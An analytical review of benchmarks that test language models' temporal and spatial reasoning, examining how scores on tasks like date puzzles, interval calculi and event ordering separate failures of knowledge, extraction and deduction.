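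Later benchmarks are harder, and models have done badly on several of them. But it is hard to tell why from the scores, because nearly every question requires several skills at once.

### Several skills in one puzzle

Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, gave 13 models from 2025 a set of 600 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to find every date that meets a list of conditions. Here is an example made up from the kinds of condition they use:

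- London hosted the Summer Olympics that year.
- Barack Obama was president of the United States.
- The month was February.
- The day was a Wednesday.
- The day of the month was later than the 20th.

The answer is February 22 and February 29, 2012. Finding it requires the years London hosted the Games (1908, 1948 and 2012) and Obama's time in office (January 2009 to January 2017). A model must interpret each condition, combine the first two to get 2012, work out which days were Wednesdays, account for the leap year, and write both dates in the required format. Wang and Dong's main measure gives credit only if the set of dates is exactly right, so a model that omits February 29 scores zero on this puzzle.

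A model that gets each of the five steps (knowledge, extraction, deduction, arithmetic and formatting) right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will solve 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the puzzles. A model that is perfect at four of the steps and gets the deduction right 59% of the time will have the same score. GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models, at 55.3% without tools, but that score alone isn't enough to tell whether its errors are spread across the steps or concentrated in deduction.

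Wang and Dong also wrote a second version of every puzzle that stated the relevant dates. In the example, the first condition would become "the year was 1908, 1948 or 2012". GPT-5's failure rate fell from 44.7% on the original puzzles to 15.3% on these, even though it still had to combine all the conditions. Most of its failures on the original puzzles therefore seem to have come from missing or misremembered facts. The remaining failures could be errors in deduction, calendar arithmetic or formatting.

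Tools closed only part of this gap. Web search improved the models' results, but explicit dates nearly always improved them more. A code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs, made GPT-5 worse on the original puzzles, with or without web search. GPT-4.1 gained from the interpreter when it was combined with search, but it also scored lower than it did with explicit dates. The interpreter's limited benefit is a little surprising, since a short program can check every date in a century against the conditions without error if the conditions are correct.

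For comparison, one of the researchers used a web browser and solved about 80% of a sample of 30 puzzles. This rough estimate from one person suggests that the original puzzles are hard for people too.

### Invented facts

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts, because a model may remember the answer to a question about real people. A program generates a random network of 5 to 30 entities, gives the entities and relations meaningless labels, and assigns a period of years to each relation. It then writes each relation as a sentence. For example, E51 might be the R17 of E23 from 2004 to 2009, and E23 might be the R21 of E32 from 2007 to 2013.

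One possible question is which entity was the R17 of E23 when E23 became the R21 of E32. E23 became the R21 of E32 in 2007, and E51 was the R17 of E23 from 2004 to 2009, so the answer is E51. This part of the benchmark has 2,800 questions of eight types.

All the facts have the same simple form, so there is little text to interpret, but a model still has to find the relevant ones. Fatemi and colleagues tested five non-reasoning models in the summer of 2024. On average, the models correctly answered 92% of the questions about when a relation started or ended, which require looking up one fact, but only 64% of the questions about who was in a relation in a given year. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the latter were harder because the model had to recognise that the year lay inside an interval.

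The hardest questions required models to list, in chronological order, all the entities that had stood in a certain relation to another entity. The average score was 32%, and sorting errors were only part of the reason. GPT-4 listed 56% of the entities that belonged in the answer, and 40% of the entities it listed were wrong. Models with similar scores may also have different weaknesses. Gemini 1.5 Pro found more of the right entities than GPT-4o (83% against 74%) but scored slightly lower (36% against 39%). Fatemi and colleagues conclude that Gemini was better at finding the entities and worse at the arithmetic needed to sort them.

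Accuracy also depended heavily on the network. It averaged 86% on networks of about 25 facts taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with the names removed. It averaged 42% on complete networks, which had about 620 facts and in which every pair of entities is related. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the difference to both the size and the structure of the networks.

Size seems to explain most of the differences in accuracy between the seven kinds of network. Accuracy falls as the number of facts rises, with two exceptions, both of less than one percentage point. More facts need not mean a longer deduction, however. Checking whether 2007 lies between 2004 and 2009 takes the same reasoning in a list of 25 facts as in a list of 620, but the longer list has more irrelevant facts to search through.

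The order of the facts also affected accuracy, although it doesn't change the correct answers. The models averaged 59% on shuffled facts and 72% when Fatemi and colleagues grouped the facts by the entity at the receiving end of the relation and sorted each group by start time. Claude 3 Sonnet gained the most, going from 46% to 74%. GPT-4 gained only 2 points and did slightly better when the facts were grouped by relation instead.

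Chronological order did not help much by itself. When the facts were sorted by start time and then by relation, the average was about 60%, and GPT-4o did worse than it had with shuffled facts. The better arrangement probably helped because it put the facts needed for each question next to each other. If so, the models' difficulty was mostly in finding facts. Autoregression could still contribute if reading from left to right makes distant facts harder to connect, but these scores can't separate that effect from an ordinary difficulty with long lists.

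The other part of *Test of Time* has 1,850 arithmetic questions. The models averaged 86% on time zones but 15% on durations, where none scored above 18%. In one duration question, Stella was born on December 16, 1999 and William on October 3, 2000, and the model must work out how many days old Stella was when William was 400 days old. Stella is 292 days older, so the answer is 692. A model that overlooks February 29, 2000 will answer 691.

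When GPT-4 got a duration question wrong, its answer was within one day of the correct one about 21% of the time, compared with about 25% for Gemini. These models often used the right method but miscounted, which is a different fault from failing to deduce what follows from the facts.

### Finding dates and comparing them

Wei and colleagues used realistic text instead. Their benchmark has 38,522 questions about news articles, long conversations between two people, and passages that a language model wrote from Wikidata facts. The 11 question types range from finding a date in the text to sorting several events and reasoning about what would change if an event had happened later. Language models also helped write the questions. Human annotators reviewed a sample, and the originals matched the reviewed versions 89% of the time, so some apparent mistakes on the full benchmark may be errors in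 the answer key.

The most useful comparison is between two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. One is the standard instruction-following version, and the other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's larger model, R1. Both have the same architecture. The table gives their scores out of 100.

| Task | Wikidata passages, standard | Wikidata passages, reasoning | Conversations, standard | Conversations, reasoning |
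|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find time expressions in the text | 71.0 | 67.7 | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Find when an event happened | 74.5 | 66.3 | 30.8 | 18.3 |
| Calculate a duration | 26.4 | 51.3 | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| Compare two durations | 63.5 | 81.2 | 42.0 | 53.3 |
| Say which of two events came first | 82.8 | 93.0 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| Put several events in order | 2.6 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The reasoning model was better at comparing events and durations, but mostly no better at finding the dates, and sometimes clearly worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that after a wrong lookup it may repeat the same reasoning instead of correcting the mistake. The conversations averaged more than 15,000 tokens and contained many phrases such as "last Saturday", which can be dated only by using the date of the conversation.

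This pattern is some evidence against the autoregressive explanation. If writing token by token were what limited these models, deduction should have been the hardest skill to improve without changing the architecture, but it improved more than extraction did. The evidence is imperfect because comparing two events in a long text also requires finding them. Ordering several events remained very hard for both versions.

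On the news articles, no model put more than 30% of the three-event timelines in the right order. Random guessing would get about 17% right. But the articles about a single topic totaled more than 500,000 tokens on average, so Wei and colleagues used a search program to select three of them for the model to read. If the program missed the article with the relevant date, the model could not have recovered that date by deduction.

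Wei and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's score on these timelines dropped by more than 10 percentage points when it used one of the search methods. The scores are consistent with a test of 29 timelines. If so, GPT-4o went from seven correct answers to four, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion about the search method.

### Ordering events that the model can date

If a model can date two events correctly but puts them in the wrong order, missing knowledge is not the reason. Two studies used this idea to distinguish missing knowledge from errors in ordering.

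*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on events from Wikipedia's pages on the years 1750 to 2023. The models had to date events and, in a separate test, say which of two events happened first. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of events. It ordered 54% of pairs correctly when the events happened in the same year, 64% when they were five years apart and 87% when they were a century apart. Command R+, an open model with 104 billion parameters, dated almost as many events correctly but ordered only 54% of pairs correctly at five years and 70% at a century.

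Wallat and colleagues find it surprising that models can date events reasonably well but still order them poorly. How surprising this is depends on the model. A model that can date 77% of events, and orders a pair at random when it can't date both, would order about 80% of pairs correctly. It would have both dates for 0.77², or 59%, of pairs and get half of the other 41% right by chance. GPT-4 was near or above this level for events 30 or more years apart and well below it for closer ones. Command R+ was below it even for events a century apart, where roughly correct dates would have been enough, so it seems to have failed to use the dates it could recall.

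The study compares average scores, so it doesn't show whether a model could date the particular events it put in the wrong order. For three of the other four models, the paper also gives identical ordering scores at gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years, which looks like a copying error.

The same study tested whether models could handle relative dates. All six could work out which year was five years ago. But when Wallat and colleagues replaced the year in a question with a phrase like "five years ago", the models missed 28 to 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. They often failed to combine a fact and a calculation that they could get right separately.

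In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly. From these they chose 100, one for each year of the 20th century, and asked GPT-4.1 to sort random lists of them. They did the same with US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 put the whole list in the right order.

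| List length | 20th-century events, GPT-4.1 | Presidents, GPT-4.1 | Presidents, GPT-5 at medium or high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 87% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | not tested | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | not possible | not possible |

GPT-4.1's collapse on longer lists of events looks dramatic, but it comes partly from the scoring. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also report Kendall's τ, which compares the number of pairs in the right order (C) with the number in the wrong order (D):

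τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

For both five and ten events, τ averaged 0.88, which means that GPT-4.1 put 94% of pairs in the right order. A list of five events has 10 pairs, so on average 0.6 of them were wrong. A list of ten has 45 pairs, so about 2.7 were wrong. GPT-4.1 was no worse at ordering a pair in lists of ten, but it had more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to lose the point. The share of correct pairs fell substantially only at 100 events, to 83%.

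When GPT-4.1 had to sort all 43 presidents on the list, it never got an exact match, yet τ was 1.000 to three decimal places. In 95% of these trials it added presidents who weren't on the list, presumably Cleveland and Trump, since everyone else was already there. It had apparently recited the list of presidents it knew from training. The 0% score therefore reflects a failure to follow the instruction to use only the names provided, rather than an inability to put presidents in order.

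In another test, GPT-4.1 had to pick out the presidents who met a condition before sorting them. When the condition was a first name beginning with A, B or C, it picked the right set in 2 of 100 trials, often because it included people whose surname began with B, such as Biden and Bush. When the condition was birth in Ohio or Virginia, it never picked the right set. It included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born elsewhere, every time. These are failures of instruction-following or knowledge that happened before any sorting. (The earlier check covered only the years of the presidencies, not birthplaces.)

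GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better when they reasoned more before answering. OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning GPT-5 does. At minimal effort, its exact-match rate on the presidents fell as the lists got longer, much as GPT-4.1's did. At low effort it made almost no mistakes, and at medium and high effort it made none. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on long lists without extended thinking, which lets it write a long chain of thought, but got perfect scores when the researchers turned it on.

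In one example of its thinking, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms of office and then marked those who were not on the list. This method is sensible, but it relies on having memorised one of the best-known sequences in American history. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested the different effort levels only on the presidents, so their results do not show whether more reasoning would also produce perfect orderings of 50 or 100 assorted events.

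### The newest scores

Some tests that were hard for earlier models, such as the one about presidents, are now nearly solved. On the smaller, human-checked version of the Wikidata test by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 99 out of 100 at finding time expressions, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93 at identifying which of two events came first.

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results from a generator that produces temporal problems at a chosen level of difficulty. When correct answers were counted only if they rested on valid reasoning rather than luck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83%, DeepSeek-R1 80.5%, GPT-5-mini 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59%.

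Averages over several difficulty levels can hide a steep decline. The 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning both averaged about 67%, but fell to 20.5% and 29.5% at the highest difficulty. They also gave right answers without valid reasoning more often than the other models did, so scoring only the final answers would have overrated them.

The smaller and cheaper models of late 2026 are still poor at identifying interval relations in stories. In October, Sakhawat and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, labelled 45% of event pairs correctly, while always answering "before" would have scored 61%. Most of the models beat that baseline on macro-F1, which gives rare and common relations equal weight. DeepSeek scored 0.270 out of 1 and GPT-6-Luna scored 0.215.

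These low scores are ambiguous in the same way as the others. Some answers were lost to formatting, and in 32 of the stories the relations in the answer key contradicted one another, so no consistent timeline could match them. Excluding those stories raised DeepSeek's score only slightly, to 0.290.

The scores on some other benchmarks are out of date. Fatemi and colleagues tested models from before the first reasoning models, and Wang and Dong tested only models from 2025. Today's best models would probably do much better on both tests, but we can't tell from the published results by how much.

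### What rising scores show

All the models in these comparisons write one token at a time, yet some improved greatly. GPT-5 failed to order long lists of presidents at minimal reasoning effort but ordered them perfectly when it reasoned more, with nothing else changed. Token-by-token generation therefore can't by itself explain the failures at minimal effort. The result also counts against the strong version of the autoregressive claim, although sorting presidents is an easy kind of deduction and a defender could reasonably ask for a harder test.

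It is hard to tell why newer models score higher. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in its ability to reason at length, and it may also know more facts, follow formats better or calculate more accurately. Any of these differences could raise its score. Models may also have seen published questions and answers during training. This is less of a concern for puzzles that a program can generate afresh. When Wang and Dong tested GPT-5 on 600 newly generated puzzles, it scored 50.1%, not far below its original 55.3%.

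Writing token by token could still be a disadvantage even though scores have risen. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 737 tokens per puzzle in standard mode and 7,862 in reasoning mode, but its accuracy rose only from 30.5% to 36.7%. A model with a different architecture might get the same benefit from less computation. The large gains on the presidents from longer reasoning also fit the theoretical result that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to answer.

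## Tests that state the facts formally

Researchers can remove extraction from a test by giving the model the relations directly. They write "A meets B" and "B is during C" instead of a story about a lecture and a storm, define both relations, and ask what follows. A wrong answer then can't come from misreading a story, but it doesn't always come from a wrong deduction either. The model may have overlooked a fact in a long list, run out of room for its reasoning, or answered in the wrong format.

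### Single steps of deduction

The 1,806 questions in *QSTRBench* cover nine calculi, three for time and six for space. A calculus here is a set of relations with rules for reasoning about them. Allen's calculus, for example, has thirteen relations between time intervals, such as "before". INDU, another temporal calculus, has 25 because it also compares how long the intervals last. It splits "before" into three relations, depending on whether the first interval is shorter than the second, equally long or longer.

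Each question asks for the converse of a relation, every relation that a composition allows, or a relation's neighbours, which are the relations that could come next if the intervals gradually moved or changed length. If a lecture is before a storm and then runs later and later, it has to meet the storm before overlapping it, so the only neighbour of "before" is "meets". An answer with even one extra or missing relation scores zero.

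Cohn and Blackwell ran GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, three times at high reasoning effort. It answered 193, 193 and 192 of the 195 interval questions correctly. Six of its seven errors were on neighbourhood questions, and the other was its only mistake in 507 composition answers. On INDU it got 660, 661 and 664 of 675 right, and 31 of the 40 errors were also on neighbourhood questions.

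Neighbourhood questions barely test whether a model can deduce new facts from stated ones, and some of the answers are debatable. GPT-5.2 repeatedly named too many neighbours for "during" and "equals". These two relations are neighbours of each other only if both ends of an interval may move at the same moment, so some of the errors may be disagreements about the definition.

Composition is the step that matters for deduction. The table shows GPT-5.2's composition errors in eight of the nine calculi. The figure for RCC-22 is a minimum, because the published counts don't fully separate its composition and converse errors.

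| Calculus | Subject | Relations | Composition answers in three runs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in time | Time | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Allen's intervals | Time | 13 | 507 | 1 |
| Intervals with durations (INDU) | Time | 25 | 1,875 | 9 |
| Compass directions | Space | 9 | 243 | 0 |
| Directions by sector | Space | 9 | 243 | 0 |
| Regions (RCC-8) | Space | 8 | 192 | 1 |
| Regions (nine-intersection model) | Space | 8 | 192 | 2 |
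| Regions with hollows (RCC-22) | Space | 22 | 1,452 | At least 233 |

The spatial calculi serve as a control. If models had a special difficulty with time, GPT-5.2 should have done worse on the temporal calculi than on the spatial ones. It did about equally well on both, except on RCC-22, which is spatial.

These results depend on written reasoning. GPT-5.1 adjusts how long it reasons, and on this benchmark it averaged only 24 tokens per question, too few for a chain of thought. It got 22% of all the questions right. Its predecessor, GPT-5, averaged 4,149 tokens and got about 90% right, and GPT-5.2 at its default setting averaged 1,845 tokens and got 89%. All three models write one token at a time, although they may differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

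Many models also fail at steps that should be trivial. Composing any relation with "equals" leaves it unchanged, yet only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 got every such question right.

### A spatial calculus that models find hard

RCC-22 describes regions that may have hollows, as a bowl does. It distinguishes a spoon in a bowl from a spoon beside the bowl, although neither overlaps the bowl itself. In three runs, GPT-5.2 answered 407, 415 and 408 of the 528 questions correctly, or about 78%, and Grok 4 also got 415. GPT-5.2 answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs.

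The number of relations can't be the reason, since INDU has more than RCC-22. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that models have seen little about RCC-22 in training. Nobody had published its list of neighbours before, and GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with relation names from the better-known RCC-8. But the paper that introduced RCC-22 has 257 citations and the INDU paper has only 124, so obscurity may not be the whole explanation. The length of the names could also contribute, since an RCC-8 name takes 1.75 tokens on average and one of the RCC-22 names takes nine.

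I̶t̶ 

Another possible reason is that RCC-22 requires the model to reason about shapes. A model can turn any interval problem into inequalities between endpoints, and INDU adds only a comparison of lengths, but RCC-22 has no equally simple translation.

The errors suggest that GPT-5.2 misunderstood some of the relations. It got the same 24 compositions wrong in all three runs, all involving two regions that lie outside each other's hollows. Random errors in long derivations would probably have affected different compositions in each run. However, a fault in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Cohn and Blackwell made the key by removing one relation from the table for a larger calculus.

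### Memory or deduction

Allen's interval algebra raises the opposite concern, that a model might remember the composition table instead of working out the answers. The table has appeared in print many times, and Allen's 1983 paper has about 13,000 citations.

Cohn and Blackwell varied how they presented the problems to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024. In one version they replaced the names of the relations with meaningless made-up words. A program generated these from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded any that came close to an English word. As long as the prompt described the relations in ordinary language, o1 did about as well with the made-up words as with the usual names, and slightly better on RCC-22.

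For RCC-8 they also swapped the names. "EQ", for example, normally means that two regions are equal, but here it meant that they touch. o1 still got 80% of the questions right, compared with 81% when the prompt gave the usual names without definitions. So o1 could answer from memory when it had only the names, and it could follow the definitions when the names were misleading.

Swapping the names doesn't completely rule out memory. As Cohn and Blackwell point out, o1 may have recognised the familiar relations from their definitions. It could then have recalled the answer from the table and translated it into the new names.

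o1's score fell to 53% when the prompt contained only nonce words and small drawings made of typed characters. This version gave o1 the fewest cues to anything it had memorised. But such drawings are hard to interpret from text, so the low score may reflect a failure to understand the relations in the first place.

### Combining several paths

A single composition is one step of algebraic closure. Khalid and colleagues tested longer deductions with a puzzle collection called STaR. In each puzzle, the model is given a network of facts and has to find the relation between two of its members. The difficulty depends on k, the number of facts on each path between the two, and b, the number of paths. The storm problem has two paths, one through the question session and one through the film clip. Each path has two facts, so k = 2 and b = 2. The prompt includes the full composition table, so the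 model doesn't have to remember or derive it.

The spatial puzzles use RCC-8 and work the same way. Suppose region A touches region B from outside, and B lies inside region C without touching its boundary. Then A either partly overlaps C or lies inside it. If A also partly overlaps a region D that touches C from outside, some of A must lie outside C, so A partly overlaps C.

Khalid and colleagues trained some models on smaller puzzles of this kind. These models did at least as well overall as o3-mini, which had no such training, but they relied largely on learning to recognise the easiest relations. The table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, the best of the models without this training.

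| Path length (k) | Paths (b) | Intervals | Regions (RCC-8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 56% | 68% |
| 8 | 3 | 34% | 56% |
| 8 | 4 | 36% | 44% |
| 9 | 1 | 78% | 90% |
| 9 | 2 | 44% | 48% |
| 9 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Guessing would get about 8% of the interval puzzles and 12.5% of the spatial ones right. Each score comes from only 50 puzzles, so a score of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%, but the drop from one path to two is too large to be chance. o3-mini did somewhat worse on intervals in most rows, perhaps because it had to choose among thirteen relations instead of eight, but additional paths lowered its scores in both calculi.

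Each path in these puzzles usually yields a disjunction (an "either … or" statement), and o3-mini struggled to combine several disjunctions. Khalid and colleagues therefore call such models "shallow disjunctive reasoners".

OpenAI hides o3-mini's full chain of thought, so the researchers examined two smaller open models. As the number of paths grew, the share that these models wrote down fell rapidly. The smaller model wrote fewer tokens on puzzles with more paths. Some correct answers came from a shortcut. A path with at most one relation other than "equals" gives the answer by itself, and the models often used such a path when they found one.

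Part of the difficulty comes from the method the models chose. Paths can split and rejoin, so the number of complete routes can be much larger than b. Khalid and colleagues print one model's attempt at a spatial puzzle with 31 facts. The puzzle has 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 150 routes from start to finish, each nine facts long. Following every route separately takes 150 × 8 = 1,200 compositions, but a solver that intersects the candidates wherever routes rejoin needs only 19 compositions and 11 intersections.

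Suppose a model gets 99.8% of compositions right, makes no other errors and never corrects a mistake. It has a 96% chance of completing 19 compositions without error, but only a 9% chance of completing 1,200. The models tried to follow whole routes, but they could use the more efficient method and still write one token at a time.

The results also have practical limits. o3-mini sometimes used up its 15,000 tokens without giving an answer. The tests date from early 2025, and Khalid and colleagues warned that newer models might soon make their conclusions obsolete.

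*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that tested the slightly newer models o3 and o4-mini on family and everyday relations, found a related weakness. Suppose John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, schoolmates are underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The fact about Eve is essential, although Eve is not on any path from Mary to Rome.

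o3 had all the rules in its prompt. It was nearly perfect when every fact it needed lay on a path between the two people or places in the question. When three of the facts lay elsewhere, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it got none of the problems with seven steps of inference right. It did slightly better on some longer problems, which Das and colleagues attribute to shortcuts. These problems don't involve time, so they support the view that models have a more general difficulty with networks of relations.

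### Larger networks and a strict checker

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on larger networks of intervals. Their benchmark, TRACEBench, has 200 questions at each of six levels of difficulty. They define the difficulty of a network as

D = |V|^1.75 × w̄

where |V| is the number of events and w̄ is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" 1.0, "meets" 1.1, "starts" and "finishes" 1.5, and "overlaps" and "during" 2.0. Converses have the same weights. Zhou and colleagues chose the exponent so that the smallest problem, with three events and two facts, would have a difficulty of about 10. The hardest level has 16 events and about 60 facts. Since 16^1.75 = 128 and the average weight is about 1.45, its difficulty is about 185.

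This formula measures the size of the network and the types of relation in it, not the length of the deduction. With 16 events there are 120 pairs, and at the hardest level the prompt states the relation for half of them. For any pair whose relation is not stated, each of the other 14 events has roughly a one-in-four chance of having a stated relation to both members, which gives about 3.5 two-step paths on average. Many of the hardest questions may therefore need only a few steps once the model has found the right facts.

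The model answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Is A after B?", and lists its reasoning steps. The main score counts a correct answer only if every listed step is valid. On this score, GPT-5-mini fell from 93.5% at the easiest level to 72.5% at the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83% and scored 75.5% at the hardest level.

A step counts as valid only if it gives exactly the set of relations that algebraic closure leaves for that pair. This rule can reject sound reasoning. In the storm problem, the first path shows that the lecture overlaps the storm, starts it or is during it. A careful solver might well write down this true statement before turning to the second path, and algebraic closure produces intermediate results of the same kind. But all four facts together leave only "overlaps", so the checker would reject the step, and with it the whole chain of reasoning.

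Zhou and colleagues label a correct answer with any invalid step "spurious guessing". Adding these answers back changes the results considerably.

| Model | Correct answer and all steps valid, hardest level | Correct answer, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.5% | 53.0% |

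Claude answered 96.9% of the questions correctly over all six levels, so its answers were no less accurate at the hardest level than on average. Some of its rejected chains probably did contain real mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues inspected a sample of the models' failures, the most common problem was a wrong inference from the given facts. But they don't report how many of the rejected steps were false and how many were true but too weak.

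The checker is also too lenient because it requires every step to be valid but doesn't require the steps to lead to the answer. A model could copy out a few of the stated facts, which would all pass, and then guess the answer.

Zhou and colleagues don't report the balance of yes and no answers, so it's unclear how well a model could score by guessing. For each pair with a single inferred relation, their generator produces 13 questions, one for each of Allen's relations. The correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other twelve. If the 200 questions at each level were a random sample, a program that always answered "no" would score about 92%. Claude did only a little better than that, and GPT-5-mini did worse at the hardest level. If half the answers were "yes", Claude's 97.5% would be much stronger evidence of deduction.

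The limit on output also affects scores. Zhou and colleagues allowed each model 8,192 tokens, and at the hardest level DeepSeek-R1 ran out on 74 of the 200 questions. It answered 125 of the other 126 correctly, with entirely valid steps in 121 cases. The questions it finished were probably easier than the ones it didn't, so a larger limit might not have brought its score close to 100%.

### A fixed limit or a growing cost

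If models had a fixed limit, their accuracy would collapse beyond a certain problem size however long they reasoned, whereas if larger problems only needed more computation, extra tokens or a more efficient method would help. The interval results seem to fit the second explanation better. DeepSeek-R1 mostly ran out of tokens, and Claude's accuracy held up as the networks grew to 16 events, although the unknown balance of yes and no answers weakens that evidence.

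Sixteen events is still a small network. The number of checks in algebraic closure can grow with the cube of the number of events, so a network of 40 events could need about 16 times as many checks as a network of 16. A limit above 16 events would not have shown up in TRACEBench.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) presents evidence for a limit that is harder to overcome. The paper reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on problems in algebra, biology and chemistry. It measures difficulty by the number of items a solver must consider together in one step. In the biology task, the models had to find species that had evolved the same genetic pattern independently. Their average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 such species to 1% with 25. On two of the algebra tasks, raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 typically increased accuracy by only 2 or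 3 percentage points.

This limit may not apply to intervals. The algebra tasks require the model to discover a rule from examples, which is different from deducing what follows from known rules. Algebraic closure also never requires a solver to consider many items at once, since a composition involves three intervals and an intersection involves two sets of candidates.

One of the chemistry tasks is closer to this. The models had to check whether all the molecules in a list had the same chemical formula, which they could do by comparing each molecule in turn with the formula of the first. Accuracy did not fall as the list grew, and was 56% with 5 molecules and 71% with 50.

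In deduction, strong models therefore seem to struggle less with single interval steps than with organising many of them. On RCC-22, however, GPT-5.2 failed even on single steps. Generating one token at a time can't by itself explain those failures, because GPT-5.2 also does this when it composes intervals almost perfectly.

Models do much worse when they have to find the relations in a story. In the tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, 82% of the relations DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave were correct for stories with 8 to 15 events, and 69% for stories with more than 40. For "overlaps" and its converse, no model scored above 0.07 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed and false answers. GPT-5.2 had almost no trouble composing those relations when they were stated formally. This suggests that overlaps are harder to recognise in a story than to reason about, but the two tests used different models.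 A fairer comparison would give the same model the same problem both as a story and as a list of relations.

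## Pipeline experiments that separate extraction from deduction

A pipeline answers a temporal question in two steps. A language model first turns the text into an event graph, and then either a solver or the same model works out the answer from the graph. Between the two steps, researchers can inspect the graph, correct it, or give it to a different reasoner. Tran's pipeline uses a solver for the second step.

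### Earlier pipelines

Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, had the model do both the extraction and the deduction. They took small networks of dated facts from a public database, changed the names and had GPT-3.5 write a story based on each network. In one story, John Thompson owns a company from 1942 to 1967 and is married to Sophia Parker from 1947 to 1953. The model learned to turn the story into a chronological list of starts and ends, then reason over that list to answer questions such as whether the ownership or the marriage began first.

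With this training, Llama2-13B, a small open model, answered 79.7% of the questions exactly right. The same model scored 64.6% when it was trained to reason directly from the story. Adding the graph alone raised the score only to 67.5%. The other 12.2 points came from better worked examples, more varied training data, and notes giving the order of the dates and the gaps between them, which the model would otherwise have had to deduce.

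Xiong and colleagues also had people check the written reasoning. After the full training, 5% of the answers had an error in the graph and 5% had a logical inconsistency, so neither step was clearly weaker.

A solver should at least remove the logical errors. *Unreasonable effectiveness of LLM reasoning* (2025) tested this by having a model extract a timeline, which a rule-based program drawing on Allen's algebra then used to answer the questions. The researchers were surprised that the program did no better than a model working from its own timeline. Both seemed to be near the limit set by extraction errors.

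That result supports Tran's view, but the similar scores hid a difference in deduction. The model made reasoning mistakes and offset some of them by guessing correctly on other questions.

Adding a solver can even lower a model's score. *TLG* (2026) reports an experiment on questions about videos, in which a model reconstructed the timeline and a program applied exact logic to it. All three versions of this pipeline scored lower than the model did when it answered directly, because the model could not tell precisely when short actions took place.

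### How Tran's pipeline works

Tran used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024, without further training. The model turns the text into an event graph with constraints on the intervals, and a symbolic engine then builds a proof one step at a time. At each step, the system calculates a "probabilistic inconsistency signal", which is meant to show when the graph is wrong.

The signal combines an estimate of the model's uncertainty, taken from its internal activations, with two bounds on how well the evidence supports the step. L is the least support that the evidence guarantees and U is the most that it allows. The penalty for a step is

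penalty = β × uncertainty + (1 − β) × max(0, ε − (U − L))

where β sets the relative weight of the two parts and ε is a threshold. Suppose ε is 0.1. If L is 0.2 and U is 0.9, the evidence leaves the matter open and the second part is zero. If the evidence conflicts, so that L is 0.7 but U is only 0.4, the second part is 0.4 before weighting. Oddly, a fully proven step, with L and U both equal to 1, also gets a small penalty of 0.1.

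When the signal passes a fixed threshold, the system attempts a repair. It retrieves more text if the model's uncertainty is the main problem, and changes the graph if the constraints contradict one another.

Tran compared the full pipeline with the model alone, a rule-based solver, and a pipeline without the signal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Synthetic Temporal-200 | TempReason L1 | TimeX-NLI | TRACIE |
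|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 |
| Rule-based solver | 100 | 100 | 63.2 | 50.0 |
| Pipeline without the signal | 100 | 100 | 68.4 | 50.3 |
| Full pipeline | 100 | 100 | 75.1 | 50.2 |

He calls the first two sets structured, TimeX-NLI semi-structured and TRACIE unstructured. The pipeline's accuracy falls as the structure becomes less explicit, so he concludes that the bottleneck is representation (converting text to an event graph), not reasoning.

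### What the perfect scores measure

The symbolic engine, not the neural network, did the deduction that produced the perfect scores, and the rule-based solver also scored 100% on both sets. These results show that the program works, but they don't measure how well Llama deduces, so they don't support Tran's conclusion that "neural logical deduction is fundamentally robust" when the model has the correct structure.

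The first row gives the only direct evidence about Llama's deduction, and it seems to count against Tran's conclusion. On its own, Llama scored 56.3% and 46.8% on the two sets where the structure was supposedly explicit.

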